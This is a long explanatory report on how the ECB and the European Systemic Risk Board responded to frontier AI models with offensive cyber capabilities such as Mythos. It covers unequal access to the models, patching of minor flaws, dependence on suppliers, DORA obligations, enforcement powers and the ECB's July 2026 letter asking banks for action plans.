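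From November, euro-area banks could also buy OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at attacking test networks than Mythos had been in April. However, the safeguards on the public version might block some of a bank's own tests.

### Why lack of access might make action more urgent

Elderson's argument that lack of access makes action more critical seems to depend on timing. Banks with Mythos can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Banks without it will have more unfixed flaws by then, so they will depend more on defences that work even when the bank doesn't know where its flaws are.

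Suppose two banks each have 100 flaws that an attacker with a model like Mythos could find. The first bank uses Mythos and fixes 80, while the second uses ordinary tools and fixes 50. Each then divides its network into separate parts, so that half of its remaining flaws no longer give access to anything important. This neutralises 10 flaws at the first bank and 25 at the second. Elderson was right in the sense that dividing the network helps the bank without Mythos more.

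The disadvantage is smaller than these figures suggest for a bank that runs mostly standard software. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw that Mythos found, every bank can install the patch, with or without access to the model. These patches don't help with programs that a bank wrote itself or with the way it has connected its systems, because nobody outside the bank is searching those on its behalf. Attackers can also study the patches to find the flaws. Project Glasswing produces more patches, so a euro-area bank that is slow to install them may be worse off because of the programme. Elderson could have used this to strengthen his case.

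The argument shows that banks without Mythos have more work to do, but it does not show that they can do it. If Mythos raises fewer false alarms than other models, as Epoch AI thought, a bank with weaker tools needs more staff time to get the same result. Elderson did not say where the staff would come from.

Events support Elderson on the narrower point that banks should not wait. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. A bank that waited for access to Mythos would have waited until at least 6 October. By then, attackers using widely available models had broken into South Korean banks, apparently through basic security lapses that the banks could have found without Mythos.

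### What a bank can do without the model

Much of the work is ordinary security practice, and Mythos would help with some parts of it far more than with others.

| Task | Without Mythos | What Mythos could add |
|---|---|---|
| List all software and machines | Possible | Little |
| Install suppliers' patches faster | Possible, with enough testers | Little |
| Divide the network into separate parts | Possible | A tougher test of whether the divisions hold |
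| Search the bank's own code | Partly possible, with public AI models | Probably fewer false alarms and more chains of minor flaws |
| Use other banks' findings | Possible for software they share | Findings about the bank's own systems |
| See what an attacker with Mythos would see | Not possible | A direct answer |

Anthropic sells some of the tools a bank would need for the fourth task. Its product Claude Security uses publicly available models, such as Opus 4.8, to scan a company's code and suggest patches. In June, Anthropic also began releasing the tools it had built to help Project Glasswing's members find flaws faster, but only to trusted security teams that asked for them.

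For the last task, the nearest substitute is a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the bank's systems. DORA already provides for a demanding version that imitates real attackers' methods. Such a test can show that a weakness is serious, but human testers have limited time and may give up on a tedious route that a model would pursue. Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank said in it-daily's *Banks worried* that until banks have the model, they cannot test "which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying".

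### Whether other AI models find the same flaws

The usefulness of Elderson's advice to search with existing AI tools depends on how well those tools find bugs. The most useful comparison is Cloudflare's, in which other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos but did not combine them. Cloudflare gave no exact count, and its comparison did not cover small models that a bank could run on its own computers.

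Two other pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Mythos did not impress curl's lead maintainer, but curl probably had few flaws left, so a better model had little chance to stand out. The ECB's researchers found that Chinese models soon caught up with Mythos on simpler tests. However, a model that scores well on these tests may not do as well on a bank's code, because tests such as CyberGym specify which flaw to look for.

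A fairer test would have a smaller model search the entire unrepaired version of a program in which Mythos found a flaw. Pointing the model to the faulty lines would make the task far too easy, because most of the difficulty is in knowing where to look. The testers would also have to run the model on the repaired version, since a model that reports a flaw in both has probably guessed. Finally, the model's training would have to predate any public description of the flaw.

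Existing tools can therefore probably find many of a bank's individual flaws, but they are weaker at working out which minor flaws combine into a serious attack. Elderson treated minor flaws as urgent mainly because of Mythos's ability to do this. A bank that cannot predict which flaws combine has to block such attacks by fixing more minor flaws than strictly necessary and separating its systems from each other.

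### The complaint that the ECB asked for results without supplying the tool

ActuIA made this complaint shortly before the ECB's meeting with banks on 26 May, arguing that the ECB could demand plans, deadlines and penetration tests but could not give European banks the tool that American banks were using. DORA requires banks to manage their IT risks and regulates how they test their defences, but it does not give them a right to any particular AI model.

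The complaint is right that the ECB lacks power, but ActuIA exaggerated what the ECB had asked for. It wrote that the ECB wanted banks to make Mythos part of their defences, whereas Elderson had told them to use the AI tools they already had. American banks had no legal right to Mythos either. The complaint would be stronger if the ECB had expected euro-area banks to find as many flaws as JPMorganChase, but Elderson set no such standard.

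Elderson said the ECB wanted American banks with more advanced technology to share information with European ones, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's account of his *Financial Times* interview. American banks were already doing this for smaller banks at home, so the idea was realistic. But an American bank can only help a European one with software they both use. Describing an unpatched flaw is also risky, because each additional person who knows about it might leak it. General lessons are safer to share, such as which kinds of system had the most flaws and which fixes caused outages.

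On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board issued a warning that called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. The board argued that giving access to only some kinds of institution or only some countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. It could not secure the access it called for, because a warning does not bind an American company or the American government.

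The ESRB feared that access would favour one category of institution, but the same warning says that it is essential to protect the most important payment and settlement systems. If Anthropic will admit only a few European organisations at first, the obvious choice is a company like Euroclear, whose failure would hurt many banks at once. Favouring such companies would probably protect the financial system better than choosing a few banks in each country. Unequal access is also easier to defend when the organisations that get it serve the banks left out than when they compete with them. Nagel's worry about competition applies mainly when some banks get access and their competitors do not.

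*AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, a paper from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, suggested that ECB supervisors lead a one-off check of the large banks, with technical help from Anthropic if possible. This would treat banks in different countries alike without giving each of them the model. But the supervisors would have to handle a list of weaknesses at the euro area's biggest banks, which would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

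### Banks with less money and fewer specialists

Access alone would not put banks on an equal footing. The ESRB pointed out that some defence costs are fixed regardless of a bank's size, and that some institutions struggle to find specialists. A security team that costs €1 million a year takes up 0.1% of a bank's budget if it spends €1 billion a year, but 10% if it spends €10 million.

The model may be one of the smaller costs. Anthropic priced Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. A run that used 100 million tokens, the limit in the AI Security Institute's network tests, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A small bank could afford that occasionally. It would then need people to tell real flaws from false alarms, repair the flaws and check that the repairs had not broken anything. A bank with two or three IT security staff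 could not get through hundreds of findings quickly.

In the United States, small banks could learn from large ones that had Mythos. Small banks in the euro area had no such help nearby in May, because the large banks there did not have the model either. That gave the small banks even more reason to focus on cheap measures, such as closing unused accounts and taking forgotten servers offline. Elderson's condition that action be "bank-specific" and "risk-based" allows for this focus.

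Weak defences at small banks can also hurt large ones. The ESRB warned that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system. According to Canepa, one scenario it outlined was a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks. Customers can't inspect a bank's code, so after a few well-publicised break-ins they might move their money to banks they assume are safer, even from small banks with strong defences.

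Many small banks buy their main banking software from a company that serves dozens of others. If that company searches its code carefully for flaws, all its clients benefit, including those that couldn't afford to do it themselves. But the banks also depend on the company to do this work, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the software may be able to reach all of them.

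## Attacks on the suppliers and utilities banks depend on

A bank that has fixed all its own flaws can still stop working if an attacker hits a company it relies on. In the ECB interview, Elderson therefore asked banks to update their resilience plans. Three weeks later, in his Zurich speech, he named the infrastructure he had in mind: cloud providers, telecommunications networks, payment systems, and electricity and water supplies.

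Supervisors worried about attacks on banks' suppliers and utilities before Mythos existed. Tuominen (2025), in *Improving banks’ resilience to hybrid threats*, described how attacks on power grids or service providers could affect banks indirectly. Elderson added that AI made such attacks more likely, but did not estimate by how much.

Whether a bank should pay for a standby system depends partly on how likely a failure is. Suppose a two-day failure of its cloud provider would cost a bank €50 million, and a standby system costs €2 million a year. If the bank expects such a failure once in 50 years, its average loss is €1 million a year and the standby is not worth buying. If it expects one every ten years, the average loss rises to €5 million a year and the standby is worth buying. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers and other banks, which matters more to a supervisor than to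 a bank counting its own losses.

### How a supplier's failure spreads

If ten banks run their payment software at the same cloud company, an attacker could use a flaw in the company's own systems to break in and shut those systems down. All ten banks would lose their payment software within minutes, even though none of them had made a mistake.

Sharing a supplier can make each bank safer but the whole group more fragile. If ten banks each ran their own system and lost it on two random days a year, they would almost never all fail on the same day. A specialist cloud company serving all ten might fail on only one day a year. That would halve each bank's outages, but all ten would be down on the same day.

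If an attack disables a supplier, the banks that depend on it may have no substitute. Moving a payment system to another cloud company takes months, and a bank can't choose a different electricity grid. Elderson noted in his speech that some functions banks buy from outside are difficult or impossible to replace, so an attack elsewhere in the supply chain can disrupt a bank that nobody targeted.

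Payments then begin to stall. A bank that can't send payments may still receive them. If it normally sends and receives €10 billion a day and loses the ability to send at midday, by evening it will be holding roughly €5 billion that other banks were expecting. Those banks may delay their own payments until they know when the money will come, which spreads the shortage to banks that have never used the cloud company.

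Customers may also lose confidence. Someone whose card stops working cannot easily tell whether the bank has a technical fault or is in financial trouble, and may move their savings elsewhere. Even a bank with plenty of capital could therefore face heavy withdrawals unrelated to its loans.

Most outages don't get this far. Many end before a shortage builds up, and a central bank can lend to banks that are short of money, as long as its systems and the banks' systems still work.

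### The attack on ICBC in 2023

Elderson illustrated the problem with a ransomware attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. He said the attack hit the bank's New York branch and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds, the step in which the seller delivers the bonds and the buyer pays. To meet its obligations, ICBC used manual workarounds, which reportedly included sending a courier across downtown Manhattan with a USB stick.

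ICBC had plenty of money but too few working computers, which is good evidence for Elderson's claim that strong finances do not keep a bank running.

The attack on ICBC is weaker evidence for Elderson's warning about suppliers, because the attackers hit the bank itself and the disruption then spread to the firms that traded with it. But ICBC was a supplier to those firms, and a resilience plan that covered only technology companies would have missed it.

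The courier workaround also offers limited reassurance, because whoever received the USB stick had working computers and time to deal with it. It might not have worked if twenty banks had sent couriers on the same afternoon, or if the recipient's systems had failed too. AI played no part in the attack, so the incident is not evidence of what a model like Mythos would add.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

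CrowdStrike, which later became a partner in Project Glasswing, sells software that monitors customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate at the time. Elderson noted in his speech that the disruption hit firms in several sectors, including finance. The cost to Fortune 500 companies alone may have exceeded $5 billion, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the board's warning.

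The failure that day was an accident, but it shows how a problem at one supplier can spread to its customers. One company's mistake disabled computers at thousands of organisations at once. The update installed automatically because security software has to keep up with new threats, so customers had little chance to test it first. A bank that speeds up its patching in response to Mythos takes on more of this risk.

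A deliberate attack through such a product could probably do more harm than CrowdStrike's update did. CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover, so it withdrew the update and explained how to repair the machines. An attacker would try to hide the cause, and might steal or destroy data before anybody noticed. But an attacker would first have to break into a security company, which should be harder than breaking into most of its customers.

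The 2017 NotPetya attack reached companies through a supplier, unlike either of Elderson's examples. Attackers slipped the destructive program into an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that the ECB counted NotPetya among the few real examples of a major cyber crisis. The ECB also said that no cyber incident had yet endangered the euro area banking system as a whole.

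### Incidents that begin at suppliers

About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider, according to the November special feature by Wendelborn and colleagues. Their breakdown of causes uses banks' DORA reports on major incidents from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

Another DORA figure, from the EU regulators' first annual report on incidents, is higher. The report attributed a third of IT failures to outside companies, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Both figures could be right, because DORA applies to insurers, investment firms and other financial companies as well as banks, and many IT failures are not cyber incidents.

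In both counts, most incidents start somewhere other than at a supplier, so banks still have plenty to fix internally. But the counts don't measure how much damage each incident does. Most of the major incidents in the ECB's data had limited impact, and one serious failure at a large cloud company could do more damage than years of such incidents.

The ECB found that a few large providers outside the EU handle much of the IT that euro area banks outsource. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, mentioned "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in his foreword to the ECB review. On 9 November, Claudia Buch told the euro area's finance ministers that AI could deepen banks' dependence on outside suppliers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche*.

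Because the providers are few, one successful attack can reach many banks. They are also foreign, so another government can order them to restrict a service. This can happen quickly, as it did in June when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. A resilience plan therefore has to cover the case where a supplier's systems still work but it is no longer allowed to serve European customers.

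Using large providers also has advantages. The ECB pointed out that they may have privileged access to the most advanced AI models and the expertise to protect their clients with them. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners in Project Glasswing, so a euro-area bank without Mythos may have been using a cloud provider that had it. The provider's access helps protect the systems it runs, but not necessarily the programs the bank puts on them.

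AI companies are also becoming suppliers to banks. Banks increasingly use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, and the ECB warned that relying on the same technology can create shared risks even when banks use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank that buys an AI tool to look for flaws should also plan for what it will do if the tool stops working.

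### The ESRB's warning of 25 June

The European Systemic Risk Board treated these dependencies as a danger to the whole financial system and issued a warning "of a general nature", which creates no new duty for any bank and sets no deadline. EU law lets the board issue a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk. The board can also issue a recommendation, whose addressees must act or explain why they have not.

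The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) could still influence banks through their supervisors. It asked authorities to reflect its concerns in their supervision and promised to reassess the risk every quarter. The board had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to *ESRB*, a notice from the law firm CMS. It published the warning on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter to banks.

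The board expected AI to weaken operational resilience in four areas:

- Time: attackers need less of it to turn a flaw into an exploit, so banks have less in which to patch safely.
- Defenders' capability: institutions have to test their systems with AI, and detect and respond to attackers who use it.
- Concentration: the financial sector depends on a few AI providers, which themselves depend on cloud companies, open-source components and other widely used software.
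- Authorities' capability: supervisors have to keep their expectations, stress tests and crisis preparations up to date as the models improve.

Concentration is closest to Elderson's concern, and the board's description of it is useful because it follows the chain beyond a bank's direct suppliers. The board also deserves credit for listing the authorities as a possible weak point. Elderson said in June that ECB supervisors have run their own crisis exercises since 2023, and that these allow for disruption to the supervisors' own IT systems.

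The ESRB's analysis describes two ways trouble could become systemic. In the first, an attacker exploits the same flaw at many institutions at once because they share software or a provider. In the second, separate attacks become so frequent that they overlap. Financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom coinciding, and cheaper attacks could make them both more common and more likely to overlap. The disruption could then spread through payments, clearing (working out who owes what after a trade) and settlement. The ESRB was most concerned about the companies that run these systems, because banks cannot easily replace them.

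It also suggested that even short outages could do harm, because several close together could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money, perhaps out of the EU.

In the most severe of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, a foreign state obtains an advanced model and secretly breaks into payment and settlement systems. It then disrupts them all at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals join in. The ESRB attached no probability to this scenario. It requires several failures, including an intelligence failure and the collapse of backup arrangements, so it is better suited to an exercise than to a forecast.

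The break-ins at 16 South Korean financial firms in the autumn partly tested the idea that separate attacks can have a cumulative effect. The reported harm was exposed customer data, not stalled payments, so the attacks reached only the early stages of the process the ESRB described.

### What a revised plan contains

A bank usually starts its plan by listing its critical services and deciding how long each can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. It then works out what could stop each service and how its staff would respond. Elderson did not tell banks what to put in their updated plans.

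| What fails | A possible first response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own data | Restore an offline copy | The copy may contain an intruder's changes |
| Cloud provider | Switch to a standby system elsewhere | It is expensive to keep ready |
| Payment system | Send the most urgent payments another way | The other route may be overloaded |
| Telecoms network | Use a second operator | Both may share the same cables |
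| Electricity | Run generators | Shops and customers may have none |

Banks have to plan their backups more carefully than they used to. Ransomware often encrypts every copy it can reach, so a bank has to keep at least one where the ransomware can't get to it. The bank also has to practise restoring from that copy, because a core banking system can't reopen until its balances match those of other banks and payment systems. In another ESRB scenario, spies stay hidden inside large banks for months. Recent backups might then be compromised, so the banks would need older copies and a way to tell which were clean.

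Manual workarounds can handle only a small share of the work. If a bank handles a million payments a day and 200 employees can each enter 100 by hand, they will get through 20,000, or 2%. The plan should therefore set which payments go first, such as wages and large payments that other banks are waiting for. Staff will also need phone numbers and instructions on paper, since they may not be able to open the electronic copies.

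Exercises should include several failures at once. A bank that rehearses a power cut one year and a cyberattack the next may not notice that both plans rely on the same phone network. A tougher exercise might simulate losing both the cloud provider and the phone network on a busy payment day, while false rumours about the bank spread online.

It should also make someone decide whether to disconnect a supplier that may have an intruder. Waiting gives the intruder more time, but disconnecting stops a service customers need. The ESRB expected automated defences to create the same dilemma. The bank should know beforehand who can make that decision outside working hours.

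Experience suggests that acting on the results takes a long time. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a severe cyber incident, and examined 28 of them in more depth. By June 2026, Elderson said, the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. That is decent progress, but more than a quarter were still outstanding about two years after the test.

A plan for leaving a provider is useful mainly when the bank has warning, for example because the provider's service is getting worse or a government may restrict it. Moving a core system can take a year or more, which is too slow to help during an attack. The new provider may also rent its computers from the same cloud company as the old one. If fifty banks tried to leave a provider at once, its competitors might not have room for them.

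### What one bank cannot fix

Even a bank with an excellent plan can't see all its dependencies. DORA requires financial institutions to keep a register of their IT suppliers, but the ESRB noted that these registers may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain. Some institutions are also exempt. Two banks might each choose a sensible backup provider without discovering that both backups run in the same building.

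Authorities can find such overlaps by comparing many banks' records. The ECB recommended mapping supply chains to find them, along with joint contingency plans and regular tests that include software companies and AI developers. It also suggested that the public could prepare by holding enough cash. Cash would help with small purchases when card payments fail, but not with paying wages or settling bonds.

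The EU already has a framework for financial authorities to share information and coordinate during a major cyber incident. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* reports that the European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee the most important IT providers under DORA, were also in contact with them about the new threats. Neither arrangement allows banks to repair a supplier's software themselves.

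This limit is behind a complaint that became public in December. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology firms and to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the threat. Microsoft's record October update suggests the largest firms issue plenty of patches, but these can arrive late or break something. A bank that rents a cloud service also often has no way to check whether the provider has patched its own machines.

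The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027. Until then, banks have to rely largely on their contracts, and a small bank has little bargaining power with Microsoft or Amazon. The Next Web pointed out in May that most euro-area banks also use many smaller software suppliers, some of which patch much less reliably than others. A bank may have more influence over those companies, but they are less likely to have had access to Mythos.

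## What the ECB could require and what it did next

DORA, which had applied since 17 January 2025, already required banks to patch flaws, prepare for disruption and monitor their suppliers. Elderson's interview added no legal duties. In July the ECB followed up his advice with a letter to banks' chief executives, who had until 31 October to submit action plans. It was still reviewing those plans in early December. By then it had found weaknesses in IT or cybersecurity at 92% of the banks examined in its annual review.

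### Why the interview bound nobody

The ECB can normally bind a bank only by addressing a formal decision to it, and the bank can usually comment on the draft first. A bank that disagrees can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review the decision, or challenge it in the EU's courts. Elderson's interview was not a formal decision, so a bank that left a minor flaw unpatched on 14 May had not disobeyed the ECB and had no decision to appeal.

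Elderson stressed in the same interview that even the ECB's formal guides are not binding, and an answer in a newsletter carries less weight than a guide. He added in a footnote to his June speech that the good practices the ECB recommends are not binding either. A bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of them, as long as it follows other practices that better suit its risks and business.

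Even so, a significant institution would have been unwise to ignore the interview. Its Joint Supervisory Team, made up of the ECB and national staff who supervise it, talks to the bank throughout the year and helps decide its annual scores. After the vice-chair had said publicly that banks should treat minor flaws differently, the bank could expect the team to ask how it treated them. It could reasonably reply that it had reviewed its approach and found it adequate, if it could show why, but failing to review it at all would have been harder to defend.

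### What DORA already required

DORA is an EU regulation, so it applies to banks without national laws to put it into effect. It covers most of what Elderson asked for in May.

| Subject | Articles of DORA | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | 4 | Apply the rules according to the bank's size, risks and complexity |
| Board responsibility | 5 | The management body answers for the handling of IT risk |
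| Risk management | 6 to 13 | Identify systems and threats, protect, detect, respond, recover and learn |
| Patching | 9 | Have documented policies for patches and updates |
| Incident reports | 17 to 19 | Classify incidents and report the major ones |
| Testing | 24 to 27 | Test important systems yearly, with realistic attacks on selected institutions |
| Suppliers | 28 to 30 | Keep a register, assess dependence, and secure rights in contracts |
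| Oversight of critical providers | 31 to 44 | EU authorities examine the providers and make recommendations |

Article 5 makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for IT risk. The body must approve the bank's strategy, set the budget and keep its knowledge up to date, including through training, so directors can't leave IT risk entirely to the head of security. Elderson relied on this principle in June when he called the new AI models "a firm-wide strategic challenge" and told management bodies to take ownership of it.

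Article 13 comes closest to Elderson's remark that lack of access is no excuse. It requires banks to follow technological developments continuously and keep up with the latest ways of countering new forms of cyberattack, with no exception for banks whose attackers might have better tools. But it doesn't require them to obtain any particular tool, so a bank was not in breach merely because it lacked Mythos.

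#### Patching deadlines

DORA itself contains little about patching. The detail is in Article 10 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, a set of technical rules that the European Commission adopted under DORA. At least once a week, banks must scan for vulnerabilities in the systems that support critical or important functions. They must test and install patches, ranking them by the seriousness of the flaw and the importance of the system. They also need an emergency procedure, deadlines for installing patches, and a way to escalate when they will miss a deadline.

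The rules do not say how long those deadlines should be. Suppose one bank gives itself 30 days to patch minor flaws but usually takes 90. A supervisor can point out that the bank isn't following its own policy. If a second bank sets a 90-day deadline and meets it, the supervisor would have to argue that the policy itself no longer suits the risk.

Elderson's interview matters mainly for the second bank. He could not shorten its 90-day deadline, but he gave a reason to think it had become too long for some flaws. If AI models can quickly chain minor flaws together, a policy that was reasonable in 2025 may be inadequate in 2026, even though the text of the law has not changed.

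Elderson's phrase "right away" is hard to take literally under the same rules. A bank that installed every patch on the day it came out, skipping the ranking and the tests, would be disregarding other parts of Article 10.

#### Incident reports

A bank that suffers a major incident must send a first report within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one within a month after that. Significant institutions send their reports to the national authority, which passes them to the ECB. Banks may also report serious threats that have not yet caused an incident.

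These deadlines were demanding when a typical attack took days, but the attackers in one of the Indian campaigns needed only a few hours. A bank could report such an attack on time and still be too late to warn others attacked the same day. Voluntary reports of failed or suspected attacks may therefore become more useful, because they can arrive before anyone has lost money.

#### Penetration tests

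DORA requires yearly tests of all systems that support critical or important functions. Authorities also select some institutions for a more demanding test, threat-led penetration testing. The testers attack the bank's live systems, because a copy might lack the forgotten account or careless setting that lets an intruder in. Significant institutions have to hire outside testers.

Elderson said in June that DORA tasked supervisors with testing whether institutions can withstand such attacks. The bank itself commissions the test, while the authorities approve its scope and confirm afterwards that it met the requirements.

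Tests are usually three years apart, which is long compared with the pace of AI in 2026. A test completed in March 2026 came before Mythos was announced, and the next would not normally be due until 2029. Authorities can ask for more frequent tests, though, and could encourage testers with access to the new models to use them.

#### Suppliers

A bank stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology from outside. Articles 28 to 30 require it to keep a register of its IT contracts, consider whether it depends too heavily on one provider, and plan how it would leave a provider that supports an important function. Contracts for such functions must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the provider.

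The bank may have trouble using these rights against a giant cloud company, so DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) directly oversee the most important providers. They published their first list of these providers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

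These authorities can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The authorities cannot fine it for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, a bank's supervisor can order the bank to suspend or end its use of the service. Because moving to another provider is slow, such an order could hurt the bank more than the provider.

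### How the ECB can enforce the rules

Article 46 of DORA makes the ECB responsible for enforcing these rules at significant institutions. The ECB's powers come mostly from Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, which set up its supervision of banks. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect a bank's premises. If it finds a weakness, it usually starts by asking the bank to correct it by a certain date.

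If that fails, Article 16 of the 2013 regulation allows the ECB to impose binding measures. It can require a bank to strengthen its procedures, present a plan for complying with the law, reduce the risks in its systems or limit part of its business. It can also remove members of the management body or make the bank hold more capital. Extra capital does little directly for operational resilience, but it is costly, so the threat of it may persuade a bank to spend money on repairs.

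The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for some breaches of EU law. If a bank disobeys an ECB decision, the ECB can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach, for at most six months. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum fine would be €1 billion and the maximum daily charge about €1.4 million.

Actual penalties have been far smaller. The ECB fined the Spanish bank ABANCA €3.145 million for knowingly reporting a 2019 cyberattack late. A missed reporting deadline is easy to prove, but it would be much harder to show that a bank broke the law by giving a minor flaw the wrong priority for repair.

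To order a particular bank to patch faster, the ECB would need evidence about that bank, such as an inspection that found important systems unpatched for months. Citing the interview would not be enough. Elderson said action had to be "bank-specific, risk-based and in line with DORA", which is therefore also the kind of action the ECB could realistically enforce.

### The starting point in 2024

In its first cyber stress test, in 2024, the ECB told the 109 banks to imagine that an attack had got past their defences and disrupted their daily business. The banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents showing how they would respond. The ECB examined 28 of them more closely. Those banks also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and show that it had worked, and supervisors visited them.

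The ECB published the results on 26 July 2024, a week after the CrowdStrike failure. It told banks they had "room for improvement", starting with how they would keep their business running after an attack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). Elderson was more positive in June 2026, saying the exercise had confirmed that banks have arrangements for responding and recovering.

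Banks have since addressed almost three-quarters of the findings, which is encouraging for their ability to recover from an attack. This progress shows little about how well they could keep out an attacker with a model like Mythos, because the exercise assumed that the attacker had already succeeded. The figure also counts every finding equally. Banks can rewrite a crisis manual in a few weeks, but replacing an old backup system may take years, so the remaining findings could include much of the hardest work.

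Lack of awareness was probably not the main obstacle. In a global survey that Elderson cited in June, 86% of banks' chief risk officers named cybersecurity and technology risk as a top priority for the next 12 months, while 62% named credit risk.

### The meeting in May and the speech in June

The ECB moved from general advice to a formal request in eight weeks. After Elderson's interviews with the newsletter and the *Financial Times*, it brought supervised banks together on 26 May. Elderson said the following week that they had discussed what the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, meant for banks' resilience and what practical steps the banks needed to take.

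The meeting imposed no obligations either, but a bank's representative could ask there about points the newsletter interview left unclear, such as whether "right away" applied to a flaw on an isolated test machine.

On 3 June, at a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich on European financial companies, Elderson said the ECB would send banks a "dear CEO letter" asking them to take proactive measures, and would then follow up with individual banks. He said the ECB wanted banks to act before attackers used the technology more widely.

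His account of Mythos had become slightly more cautious since May. In the interview he had listed its three abilities as facts, but he now said that tools like it "appear to be" significantly more advanced in those three ways. He still mentioned the danger of combining minor flaws, but he spoke of "timely patching" instead of repeating that banks must fix such flaws right away.

He was firmer about money, saying that resilience takes several years of investment in people, systems and governance, and that banks' strong profits gave them an opportunity to pay for it. In November, the ECB told euro area finance ministers that banks were paying out around half of their profits through dividends and share buybacks (*Written overview for the exchange of views*, 2026). A typical large bank could therefore spend more on security without cutting its lending, although its shareholders might object.

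Elderson admitted that small banks may struggle to find the money. He called this "no reason for inaction", much as he had said in May of the lack of access to Mythos. He was open to simplifying the rules for small banks in some areas, for example by letting more of them use the EU's lighter regime for small and non-complex institutions, but he did not want this to weaken their risk management.

### The July letter

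Buch did not mention Mythos or Anthropic in the letter of 7 July. She described a long-term change rather than "a risk tied to any single tool", and wrote that the new models mostly make existing risks arrive faster and on a larger scale.

This framing was sensible. A plan built around Mythos would have started to look dated within months, because by December OpenAI's models were outperforming Mythos's April results on harder tests. Leaving out the name also avoided another argument over who had access to the model.

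Buch asked each bank to assess the new threats without delay and draw up an action plan. The plan had to name the systems the bank would protect and set out concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. Each bank had to send its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team by 31 October.

In the main part of the letter, she gave three short-term priorities:

- Speed up the handling of vulnerabilities and patches at scale.
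- Improve monitoring and detection, including with AI.
- Check that the bank's management of outside suppliers is good enough for the new situation.

An annex added that training should extend to customers and suppliers where appropriate.

Other measures, such as replacing old technology, would take longer. Buch suggested exercises simulating fast, high-volume attacks, zero-days and the loss of a cloud service to improve banks' ability to recover. These suggestions build on Elderson's request in May to update resilience plans.

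Buch also suggested that banks look beyond IT and consider whether their wider limits on risk, including their policies for granting loans, still fit the threat. She did not explain the connection with loans, but she may have been thinking of borrowers, since a company that loses its systems in a cyberattack may be unable to repay its bank.

Buch also told banks to fix without delay the problems that supervisors had already found, including in the 2024 stress test. This is probably the most enforceable part of the letter, because supervisors already have the evidence and have told each bank what to fix, so they can quickly check whether it has done so.

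#### What Buch gave banks in return

The ECB postponed the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire, in which banks assess their own IT risks, from September 2026 to February 2027. The specialists who fill in such questionnaires often also have to reduce the risks, so the delay gave them more time to do that. Buch was also willing to consider, case by case, changes to inspections and to less urgent fixes arising from earlier reviews.

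Because of the delay, the ECB's supervisors would not have a full set of new questionnaire answers until February, although they received the action plans in October. In the meantime, they had less comparable information to judge whether a bank's plan dealt with its biggest weaknesses.

### What the letter added and what it softened

| Subject | Interview in May | Letter in July |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | Euro area banks | Chief executives of significant institutions |
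| Mythos | A game-changer | Not named |
| Minor flaws | Fix right away | Not singled out |
| Searching with AI | Use the tools already available | Use them where appropriate, after weighing risks and with human oversight |
| Suppliers and utilities | Plan for attacks on them | Also check suppliers' readiness and update contracts |
| Deadline | None | Plan due by 31 October |
| Follow-up | Share good practices where possible | Supervisors monitor each plan and compare all of them |

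Buch mainly added a deadline and a supervisor who would check the result. In May, a chief executive could agree with Elderson's answer and do nothing, but after July a chief executive without a plan would have to explain why to the Joint Supervisory Team.

The letter was still not a formal decision. Buch wrote that the ECB was "calling on" banks and that they "should" submit plans, and she offered the actions in the annex "for consideration". DORA gave the request legal weight. It obliges banks to review how they manage IT risk at least once a year and when supervisors instruct them to, and supervisors can ask for a report on that review. A bank that refused to send a plan could therefore expect a more formal demand.

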